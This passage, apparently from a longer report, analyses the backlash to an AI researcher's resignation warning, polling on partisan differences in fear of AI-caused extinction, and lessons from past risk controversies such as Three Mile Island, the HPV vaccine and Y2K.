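Critics of this kind don't need to attack the speaker. Lambert describes Coxon as genuine and well-intentioned. Marcus opens his rebuttal by defending Coxon against false stories, including an unsupported claim that he was a Democratic operative. Another sceptic, the psychologist Steven Pinker, writes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that he turned down a public debate with the blogger Scott Alexander, with money at stake, because he thinks competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth.

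### Who attacked the warnings

Much of the backlash was about people rather than arguments. Two days after the thread, the conservative site Townhall published Bolt's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), under a headline saying that the story had become "a lot more complicated".

For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts from X, and identified dozens of accounts that were promoting the backlash. Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that presses AI companies on safety, so he is a party to the dispute. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Versions of these arguments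 had long circulated, but each spiked just after Coxon resigned.

Johnston traces much of the activity to an overlapping network:

- **Political groups:** Leading The Future and Innovation Council Action, which have industry ties, and Alliance For The Future, which opposes regulation and doesn't disclose its donors.
- **Investors and media:** the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this political advocacy, and the *All-In* podcast.
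- **Government:** the White House, which shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

He also found that people with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and the "Health Ranger" Mike Adams, posted heavily. A few on the left, including Jim Stewartson, dismissed the fears as industry hype.

The analysis is good evidence that people with industry connections took part in the backlash, often and loudly. It is weak evidence that they were responsible for it, because Johnston chose accounts that had promoted it. If 30 of 50 selected accounts had industry ties, but 5,000 accounts were making the same attacks and none of the others had ties, the industry's share of those accounts would be 0.6%, not 60%. The 30 might still have had more influence than the rest if they had most of the readers, so a fairer study would sample posts at random and weight them by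 views.

The spikes don't prove coordination either, because everyone was reacting to the same thread. Coxon's supporters presumably posted more that week too. It would have helped to compare these accounts with supporters' accounts selected in the same way.

Matching text is better evidence. In January 2026, Johnston's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* reported suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced AI chips from China. Even then, Johnston only raised the question of whether the influencers had been paid. Bank records or a leaked set of instructions would answer it.

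### Who paid for the warnings

Johnston acknowledges that many well-funded groups are also trying to spread the message about AI risk. The clearest examples of their work are the sponsored YouTube videos described earlier. These reached large audiences for a campaign, but even ControlAI's SciShow episode got only about 1% as many views as Coxon's thread.

People dispute whether anyone paid to promote the thread itself. Paddo reports that the Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and that three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. The timing shows planning. Lambert suspects Coxon also asked advocacy groups for help, and regards that as normal practice.

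Pirate Wires made a more serious charge on 24 September. Unnamed sources told it that DEY., a public relations firm with many clients in AI safety, was booking Jacob Coxon's interviews, although Coxon had said he wasn't working with any third-party organisation. One source added that the firm had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with the announcement. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the post to the forum Free Republic as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

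These sources deserve the same caution as Johnston's sample, because they are anonymous and Mike Solana, the founder of Pirate Wires, has worked for the venture capital firm Founders Fund. If DEY. began helping after the thread spread, Coxon's denial could have been true when he made it. If DEY. was involved before then, he misled people about his publicity, and they would have reason to trust him less on other matters. In either case, we would still not know who paid DEY. or whether Coxon believes what he wrote.

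The evidence for the older funding links is weaker. Goertzel reports that Coxon held a fellowship in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college of political technology that has reportedly taken money from effective-altruist funds. He also reports that Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Goertzel took the figure from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings, and admits that it is "online gossip" now that the individual records no longer seem to be public.

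A scholarship four years earlier is also weak evidence that anyone paid for the thread. According to Goertzel, Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so the same connection links Coxon to the company he denounced.

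## What surveys show about alarm, party and ideology

Pollsters try to find out what people believe, which the number of views on Coxon's thread can't show. They put one question to a sample that resembles the whole country, including the many people who never post. If they repeat the question over several years, they can also show whether liberals' and conservatives' views are diverging. Cultural cognition theory predicts that they will diverge once a position on AI risk signals which side someone is on.

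### A gap that opened from one side

The clearest sign of division comes from the polling firm YouGov. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the shares of Americans who were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity in 2023 and in September 2026:

| | 2023 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% | +19 |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% | −1 |
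| Gap (liberals minus conservatives) | −3 | +17 | +20 |

Liberals started out slightly less worried than conservatives and ended up much more worried. The rise in liberals' worry accounts for 19 of the 20 points by which the gap moved. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the shift. If each poll included about 300 liberals and 350 conservatives, for example, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be about 11 points.

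This result fits poorly with the idea that conservatives dismiss the risk to protect their identity. If conservatives had come to associate fear of AI with their political opponents, fewer of them should report it now than in 2023, but the share who do has hardly changed. In the Zika experiment, by contrast, the global warming story widened the gap because hierarchical individualists became less worried.

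A defender of the theory could reply that AI became far more capable in those three years, so everyone should have become more worried, and conservatives resisted. That may be right, but confirming it would require knowing how much more worried conservatives would have become if they had no identity to protect, which a survey can't measure.

Comparing two dates can also miss changes between them. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI...* (2023) found 46% of 20,810 adults very or somewhat concerned in April 2023, and when YouGov asked again that November, the figure was 43%. By late 2024 it was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which reports a survey of 1,110 adults. If conservatives made up a third of that sample and were still at 44%, everyone else must have averaged 32%. It seems more likely that conservatives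 also became less worried, then more worried again. In that case, they did respond to something between 2024 and 2026, and it would be inaccurate to call their concern "steady".

### Surveys that found little division

In other surveys, the parties look almost identical. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats surveyed in June 2025 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. According to Pew's text, reposted by the blog prorevnews (2026), Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, but the concerned share of Republicans had dropped by 9 points since 2023 while Democrats' concern grew.

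*Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, found in an October 2025 survey that 84.2% of Republicans, 85.2% of Democrats and 86.8% of independents saw AI as at least somewhat risky. The same month, Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychology studies, asked Americans about 16 worries about AI. According to Travis M.'s technical report, political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern. All the demographic measures together explained 8% of the variance, so knowing them would reduce the typical error in guessing someone's concern by only about 4%.

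The 8% figure is compatible with a large political gap. If two groups were the same size, and 61% of one and 44% of the other were concerned, as in YouGov's latest figures, knowing which group people belonged to would explain about 3% of the variance, because people within each group differ so much from one another. The finding of no significant political effect, however, does conflict with YouGov's.

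An earlier study, *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy et al., 2023), measured values instead of party in a survey of 3,524 US adults about six uses of AI. Individualism and egalitarianism, the kinds of values that Kahan's scales measure, helped predict attitudes, as did a general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology. This supports cultural cognition in a weak sense. However, the study concerned particular applications of AI rather than extinction, and it can't separate the influence of a group from the influence of values that people hold for their own reasons.

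### Why the gaps differ so much

Polls taken within days of each other in September 2026 differ on how divided Americans are. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a modest difference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump voters in Public First's online survey of 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, found a small difference over whether to put safety or innovation first. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a wide difference in a poll for the Economist on 18–21 September. So does a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

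The table shows these alongside the earlier surveys and a YouGov survey from February and March 2026 that asked whether "a technology", not specifically AI, would end the human race.

| Source and date | What people said | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison, October 2025 | AI is at least somewhat risky | 85% | 84% | 1 |
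| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| The Express Tribune, 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September 2026 | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
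| Fortune, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

"Left" and "right" mean Democrats and Republicans, except in the Politico poll, where they mean Harris and Trump voters, and in YouGov's series on AI ending humanity, where they mean liberals and conservatives.

The smallest gaps are in the oldest surveys, so Americans may have become more divided since 2025. But the September gaps range from 7 points to about 25, and opinion can't have changed that much in a week or so. Much of that variation must come from differences between the questions.

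Part of the difference comes from the level of concern each question measures. Suppose 53% of Democrats call the risks very serious, 32% somewhat serious and 15% not serious, and the Republican figures are 29%, 56% and 15%. (The 53% and 29% are YouGov's, and the rest are invented.) A pollster who combines the two "serious" answers will report 85% in both parties and no gap, while one who counts only "very serious" will report a gap of 24 points. Wisconsin's question was of the first kind, and when about 85% of every group agrees, there isn't much room for a gap.

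Party differences also depend on the kind of harm. In YouGov's survey on technology in general, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to worry about economic inequality (70% against 44%) and the environment (75% against 39%), while Republicans were more likely to worry about moral values (75% against 63%). Such differences can cancel out in a score that averages many worries, like Clearer Thinking's. Conservatives in the Clearer Thinking study did worry slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

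Party and ideology aren't interchangeable. Suppose half of Democrats are liberals, three-quarters of Republicans are conservatives, and everyone else in both parties is moderate. If 61% of liberals, 50% of moderates and 44% of conservatives are concerned, then 55.5% of Democrats and 45.5% of Republicans are concerned. The same opinions produce a 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives but a 10-point gap between the parties.

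People can want AI regulation without trusting the government to do it well. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% of Americans said in February and March that the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Fox News found in December 2025 that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to a race with countries like China, although liberals favored caution more than conservatives did. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats, previously the less doubtful party, had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI.

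This suggests a simpler explanation for the trend than identity protection. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and people may find a powerful technology less frightening when politicians they trust are in charge of it. Democrats would then have become more worried, and Republicans less, even if neither group cared what its friends thought. This explanation fits Pew's party figures well and the rise among liberals, but not the lack of a net fall among conservatives. If it is right, the gap should shrink or reverse if a Democrat wins the presidency, and repeating the same questions after 2028 would test it.

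### Before and after the resignation thread

Most of the high figures for alarm from September 2026 have no earlier figure to compare them with, so alarm may have been just as high in August. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the Politico poll, 17% considered it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

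Quinnipiac found little change where it had an earlier poll for comparison. In September, 53% of people thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same as in March. This is weak evidence about the thread's effect on perceived catastrophic risk, because someone could easily become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make their daily life worse. But it does suggest that the alarm in September didn't lead to a general dislike of AI.

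None of the three comparisons here shows a rise after the thread in the share of people who think AI is developing too fast, and two show a fall. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports AP-NORC's result of 64%. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the share at 63% in February, which suggests no change. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, leaving almost nobody undecided. Among people who gave an opinion, the share saying "too fast" was 75% in Pew's survey and 65% in AP-NORC's. An article by YouGov (2026) puts the share at 71% in early May, also higher than AP-NORC's figure. I would not read much into the fall, since each comparison is between different pollsters.

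The same comparison looks different by party. In the YouGov poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the Democratic share was about three-quarters, but the Republican share was only about half. If that drop of roughly 16 points is real, it is the best evidence in these polls that Republicans backed away from a warning, and it would fit with Trump calling fears about AI a hoax on 14 September. But the change of pollster could also have produced much of the drop.

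Republicans had not simply adopted Trump's position, though. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy and 42% weren't sure. In the Politico poll, 44% of Trump voters wanted to pause AI development.

Overall concern about AI can also hold steady while age groups move in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited in June 2026, the same as in 2023. Over those three years, the share rose from 42% to 55% among people under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

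The September polls can't show whether any change lasted. On 5 November, YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) covered the same subject as YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) had in January, when 26% of Americans expected the effects to be positive. But that question has the same weakness as Quinnipiac's question about daily life, because a person's fear of extinction can rise or fall without changing their answer. A better test would be for the same pollster to repeat the extinction question some months after the news coverage had died down.

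### Believing it without ranking it

A thread can make a risk more salient without changing anyone's estimate of it, and the salience of AI had plenty of room to rise. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

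Jain also reports that 25% of voters held the first view without ranking AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in 14 of the people who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about one in 18 named AI. So believing that AI will probably kill everyone made people hardly any more likely to treat it as a political priority. (The published figures are rounded, so the true difference could be somewhat larger or smaller.)

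Some of those voters may not have meant their answer literally, or may have been thinking of a distant century. Others may feel that voting can't do anything about it. An increase in salience could have large political effects even if belief stayed the same. For example, if the share naming AI as a top issue rose from 6% to 12%, candidates would hear about it from twice as many voters. YouGov's headline about concerns "rising quickly" is consistent with more people thinking about AI in September, but only a repeated question about people's top issues can track salience.

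About half of the Americans in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of people had little or no trust in those leaders, so many Americans evidently distrust the companies but still think the warnings are sincere.

### What the wording does

The estimates above run from 27% to 73%, and differences in question wording explain much of that range. Jain's poll asked whether extinction was likely. Quinnipiac asked about concern that future AI systems "could potentially" threaten human survival, and YouGov also asked about concern. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely can give the same answer to a question about concern as someone who expects one, and the same is true of Hoes and Gilardi's "capability" measure.

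To avoid this, Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023 with questions that built on YouGov's, asking separately about worry and about the risk of extinction within 10 and 50 years. In Britain, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked whether the end of all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". Including both answers in the question gives less of a hint that a sensible person ought to be worried.

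Surveys that ask people to agree or disagree are particularly prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. In the Wisconsin survey, 69.5% of people at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. If the same people answered both items, at least 21% agreed with both. Both statements could be true, but some of those people may have agreed regardless of what the statements said.

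Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, is a better objection to a single figure than to a trend. If it adds 10 points every year, it doesn't affect the change between years. It could explain YouGov's ideological gap only if liberals had become much more prone to it since 2023 and conservatives had not.

A survey question about extinction also doesn't show how people imagine it happening. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Online arguments about whether machines will escape human control may therefore not address what worries many people.

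### Britain, and people who use AI

American party affiliation can't explain alarm in other countries. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in the UK in April 2026 and found that 41% were afraid of AI and only 24% thought it positive for humanity. Respondents were asked to agree or disagree with statements, and a tendency to agree may have inflated both figures. After the September warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain too. British readers saw much of the same coverage but don't belong to either American party, so they would be a useful comparison group. If worry rose equally among supporters of every British party but divided Americans, the division would probably have more to do with American politics than with the content of the warnings.

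Surveys that link people's worries to their habits mostly ask about AI tools, not social media. In one by YouGov, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The two groups were almost equally worried about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so frequent users weren't simply more anxious about everything. Similarly, 49% of people in the late-2024 survey who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned.

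Using a chatbot may make its power easier to believe in, or chatbot users may also spend more time online, where they see more warnings. A survey would have to measure both habits to tell these explanations apart. It would also have to distinguish a rationalist forum from a feed full of jokes about doomers, since "uses social media daily" covers both.

### Why a poll can't identify the cause

A poll, like a record of posts, can't rule out self-selection. If regular LessWrong readers turned out to be more worried about extinction than everyone else, a larger sample would measure the difference more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether reading the site had made them more worried or worried people were more likely to read it.

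Trends are hard to interpret because other events also change opinion, and between 2023 and September 2026 AI improved quickly and the presidency changed hands. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinion about AI is rare, so there are seldom enough survey waves to match a change to a particular event.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly would work better. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports two survey waves, with 1,330 people in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. Of the people in the first wave, 93% also took part in the second. Both waves ended before Coxon resigned, so they provide a baseline for individuals as well as the country. A later wave could ask the same people whether they had seen the thread.

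Suppose the share worried about extinction rose from 40% to 52% among people who saw Coxon's thread and from 30% to 37% among people who didn't. The second group's 7-point rise is a rough estimate of the effect of other news, leaving 5 points that the thread might explain. But people who saw the thread probably also saw the replies, jokes and backlash, and were more interested in AI to begin with. The 5 points would therefore reflect the kind of person who was on X that week as much as anything Coxon wrote.

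## What earlier risk controversies teach

Pollsters have tracked fear of human extinction from AI for only a few years. With older dangers, we can compare how alarmed people were with what later happened. A few chosen cases can show what divides people over a risk and how they later judge a warning, but not how often alarm is justified.

### Three Mile Island, and radon at home

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Kasperson and colleagues judged that the radioactivity it released was unlikely to kill anyone, but that few accidents in American history had led to such serious consequences for society. The consequences they list are stricter rules, reduced operation of reactors worldwide, greater public opposition to nuclear power and devastating losses for the plant's owner. They suspect that the accident also made people more worried about chemical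 plants and genetic engineering.

Before the 1979 accident, experts were very uncertain about how likely such an accident was. The official Rasmussen report of 1975 put the chance at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year. With 70 reactors running, that range runs from about one accident every four years to one every 360 years. The estimate also ignored human error, and operators' mistakes made the 1979 accident much worse. People therefore had some reason to trust the industry less afterwards. In *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, Kasperson (2012) describes distrust of institutions and their managers as an important factor in amplifying such risks.

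Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that American reactor construction was already declining before the Three Mile Island accident, which often gets the blame for ending it. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants and cancelled nine. High borrowing costs and weak demand for electricity caused much of the decline, and public opposition caused only some of it. The accident may still have prevented a recovery.

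Chernobyl and Fukushima later showed that reactors can release large amounts of radiation, so people had some reason to take Three Mile Island as a sign of worse to come. Avoiding nuclear power also had a drawback. John Graham, a critic of precaution, argues that doing so left the United States deeply dependent on fossil fuels.

People reacted very differently to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. In 1984 Stanley Watras, an engineer at another Pennsylvania nuclear plant, kept setting off its radiation alarms on his way to work because his house was full of radon. The US Environmental Protection Agency attributes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year to the gas, yet the public has shown little interest in it.

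Radon shows that perceived risk can be attenuated without any dispute, since experts broadly agreed about the danger and no political party campaigned on denying it. One likely reason is that radon occurs naturally, so a homeowner who finds it has no company to blame and has to pay for the repair. People can blame companies for AI, which makes this kind of neglect less likely. Even so, the American voters who think AI will probably cause extinction but don't rank it among their top issues are a little like homeowners who have heard of radon but never bought a test.

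### Two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses

Human papillomavirus (HPV) is the main cause of cervical cancer, which kills about 3,000 American women a year. In 2006 federal regulators approved Merck's vaccine, Gardasil, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended it for girls aged 11 and 12. Dozens of states considered bills to require it for school, and all but one rejected them.

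Like HPV, hepatitis B is sexually transmitted and causes cancer, but states had added its vaccine to their school requirements without controversy. The Cultural Cognition Project notes that the national hepatitis B vaccination rate stayed above 90% while legislatures fought over the HPV vaccine.

Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, trace the difference to how Merck introduced its product:

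- **A vaccine only for girls.** Merck sought fast-track approval, which regulators could grant only for women and girls because of cervical cancer. The press then ran headlines such as "The Slut Shot".
- **A campaign for new laws.** Merck paid for lobbying by Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion.
- **Money for a conservative ally.** Merck also agreed to make large campaign contributions to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who ordered the vaccine for schoolgirls. Reporters discovered the contributions, and the legislature overturned the order before anyone had received a shot.

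State health boards normally decide which vaccines schools require, with little attention from politicians. Groups on the religious right had promised not to oppose Gardasil's approval if nobody tried to make it compulsory. Had nobody done so, most parents would probably have heard about the vaccine from their children's doctor. Kahan and Landrum expect the ordinary route would have led to approval for both sexes within three years. They mention a possible commercial reason for the hurry: a rival vaccine was on its way. But some girls would have caught the virus during the wait, and the vaccine doesn't help those already infected.

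Experiments support part of this account. Kahan reports in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* that people divided more sharply over HPV vaccination when news reports, or just the appearance of fictional advocates, suggested that cultural groups were fighting over it. People of all outlooks also gave great weight to public health experts, and the division disappeared when the groups formed the same impression of what those experts thought.

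The historical comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two vaccines differed in other ways. For example, doctors can give the hepatitis B vaccine to babies, so parents don't have to think about a daughter's future sex life. Balanced information about the HPV vaccine also divided people in Kahan's experiments, even though it didn't mention Merck's campaign, so a quieter introduction might have reduced the conflict without preventing it. Rhode Island added the vaccine to its school requirements by the ordinary route in 2015, but one state's experience nine years later is limited evidence.

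### Climate change and the consensus message

Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet, and it has warmed much as they expected, but Americans remain divided on the issue. In the 1970s, environmental laws had support from both parties. A movement against those laws later helped make the environment, and then the climate, a partisan subject. A person's view of climate change is now almost as strong an indicator of their politics as their party is.

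Kahan and Landrum argue that people of all outlooks want to follow scientific experts, but rely on people with similar values to tell them what most experts think. Groups can therefore end up with opposite beliefs about what scientists have concluded.

Consensus messages are meant to correct misperceptions of scientific agreement by reporting how many scientists agree. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested one on 10,527 people in 27 countries. Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree reduced misperceptions of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations. It increased people's own belief in climate change by no more than 0.10 standard deviations and did not directly increase support for public action. The message didn't polarise people, and it worked better on those whose initial estimates of the consensus were less accurate, including many on the right.

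So people learned what scientists think but changed their own minds only a little. Many already believed in climate change, so their views couldn't shift much, and one sentence is little compared with decades of argument. Still, the result suggests that ignorance of the consensus explains only part of the division.

### The Y2K bug

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so engineers feared that the programs would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, estimates that the United States spent $100 billion on the problem. According to *Public response to Y2K* (2003), newspaper predictions ranged from a day or two of trouble at the bank to failures of electricity, telephones and food distribution.

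Some experts, such as the computer scientist Ross Anderson, were calm about the millennium bug. After examining systems across Cambridge University, he published *The Millennium Bug: Reasons not to Panic* in December 1999. He complained that many organisations had spent large sums but refused to share their findings.

The public had largely calmed down too. Gallup found that the share of Americans expecting major problems from Y2K fell from 34% in December 1998 to 7% a year later. The date then passed with mostly minor faults. In a later YouGov poll of Americans aged 30 and over, 57% said people had been too concerned.

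People still dispute whether the spending was necessary. Martyn Thomas argues in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that it was. Thomas led Y2K services for the consultancy Deloitte, so he has an interest in the answer, but he gives specific examples. When a Swedish nuclear plant set its clocks forward to 1 January 2000, the computers shut down the reactor. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would have failed to fire. One fault that engineers missed gave more than 150 pregnant women incorrect Down's syndrome test results.

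The economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K scare* (2004), argues that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. He had said so publicly before 1 January 2000, so he too has an interest in the conclusion. Small businesses and countries that did little had hardly any trouble. He thinks most organisations should have fixed faults as they appeared and reserved the expensive checks for a few critical systems. The lack of trouble in 1999 was also a sign that the danger was overestimated, since the consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of the failures to happen that year.

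Thomas replies that latecomers benefited from other people's work. Suppliers had already corrected their products, and automated tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few pennies. Italy, the sceptics' favourite example, had also worked on the problem, spending by one estimate $97 per telephone line in 1999, about half the American figure of $195.

The Senate committee thought the money was well spent, but one of its own figures supports Quiggin's argument. Analysts had predicted that 2–3% of the chips built into machinery would fail, and later testing suggested 0.001%. The forecast was at least 2,000 times too high, and those chips were central to the most apocalyptic predictions. But the errors in ordinary software were real. The evidence fits the view that repairs to critical systems prevented serious trouble, while much of the other checking was unnecessary.

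Some Y2K failures also went unreported. The committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to an international monitoring centre, although reliable news services had described many incidents there. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, says that many people abroad were simply embarrassed.

### When a successful warning looks false

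The prevention paradox, in the sense that became popular during the COVID-19 pandemic, is that successful prevention removes the evidence that anyone needed it. (Epidemiologists also use the term for a different problem, that a measure can help a population greatly while doing little for each person in it.)

An example with invented probabilities shows how this works. On the last day of 1999, someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Y2K would cause serious failures if nobody repaired anything. If the threat is false, a quiet New Year is certain. If it is real, the chance of a quiet New Year depends on how much a country has repaired. The last column applies Bayes' rule:

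| Repairs in the country | Chance of a quiet New Year if the threat is real | Belief in the threat after a quiet New Year |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly complete | 95% | 49% |
| Partial | 70% | 41% |
| None | 20% | 17% |

A quiet day in a country that had fully repaired its computers is weak evidence about whether the Y2K threat was real. Only places that did little can provide much evidence, which is why people keep arguing about Italy. Someone who thinks Italy did nothing should conclude that the threat was probably false, while someone who thinks Italy was partly protected should remain unsure.

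Quiggin adds that managers had an incentive to overspend. They could expect blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if they waited and something broke, whereas if they spent too much, they could credit the spending for the lack of trouble. In *Y2K*, looking back after 25 years, Quiggin finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

Critics then used the apparent false alarm against other warnings. *An echo of Y2K* (Quiggin, 2009) reports that self-described climate sceptics mostly went along with the Y2K effort until the date passed, then made it a staple of their case against climate science. Thomas also objects to this argument. A quiet New Year was only weak evidence that the Y2K warnings were wrong, and it was no evidence about the climate.

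### Counting false alarms

Critics of precaution say that governments often regulate dangers that don't exist. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies on early warnings that authorities had ignored for too long. The agency asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake but received no suitable ones. For the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Hansen and Tickner searched for false alarms themselves.

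The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them in publications by a few critics. A case counted as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was absent.

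Only four cases qualified:

- the US decision to plant extra corn in 1971, in case a crop disease returned;
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin;
- the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976;
- American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and the science was still unsettled for about another third. The rest included alarms that no regulator had acted on and cases in which critics had considered only one of several possible harms.

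Hansen and Tickner's count of 88 cases doesn't establish their conclusion that false alarms are few and that fear of them is misplaced. The cases are ones that critics had called false alarms, not a sample of warnings, so the result mainly shows that the critics' lists were unreliable. Measuring how often warnings are false would require a list of warnings drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out.

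The Scientific Alliance, a British group hostile to the precautionary principle, raised other objections in an article published by Cambridge Network. It called the confidence threshold subjective and complained that the definition excludes any alarm that didn't lead to regulation. It also accused the review of treating the supposed dangers of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine as an open question. That seems unfair, because the chapter reports that the evidence doesn't support a link with autism and classifies the case as an unregulated alarm.

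But the MMR case shows why the complaint about the definition matters. The scare led British parents to refuse the vaccine, and vaccination rates fell. The review doesn't count the scare as a false alarm, because no government restricted the vaccine. It therefore misses many of the secondary effects that interest amplification researchers, and it would also miss a baseless online panic about AI that regulators ignored.

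The swine flu case shows that acting on a false alarm can still be reasonable. In January 1976 a new strain resembling the deadly 1918 virus made twelve soldiers ill at an army base in New Jersey, and one died. The government set aside $135 million for vaccines, and 40 million people had been vaccinated by the time it became clear that no epidemic was coming. The 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, the $135 million was worth spending as long as the probability of a pandemic was above about 3.5%.

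That calculation leaves out the harm from the vaccinations, which led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested producing the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but according to the minutes the advisory committee never really discussed the idea. Storing the vaccine would have kept most of the protection but risked delivering it too late.

### How AI differs

| Risk | Harm or failures people could already observe | Expert agreement | Who gave the main warnings |
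|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Few at first, then Chernobyl | Low on probability | Critics of the industry |
| Radon | Lung cancer | High | Health agencies |
| HPV | Cervical cancer | High on the vaccine's benefits | Health agencies and the vaccine's maker |
| Climate change | Rising temperatures | Very high | Scientists |
| Y2K | Failures in tests | Low on severity | Engineers and consultants |
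| AI catastrophe | Failures in tests, but no catastrophe | Low on probability | Researchers, including AI companies' own staff |

Y2K is the closest match to AI risk, though it was much easier to test. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and see what broke, but nobody can yet test the abilities that future AI models will have. People could also judge the Y2K predictions once the date had passed, while most warnings about AI have no such date, or have one decades away.

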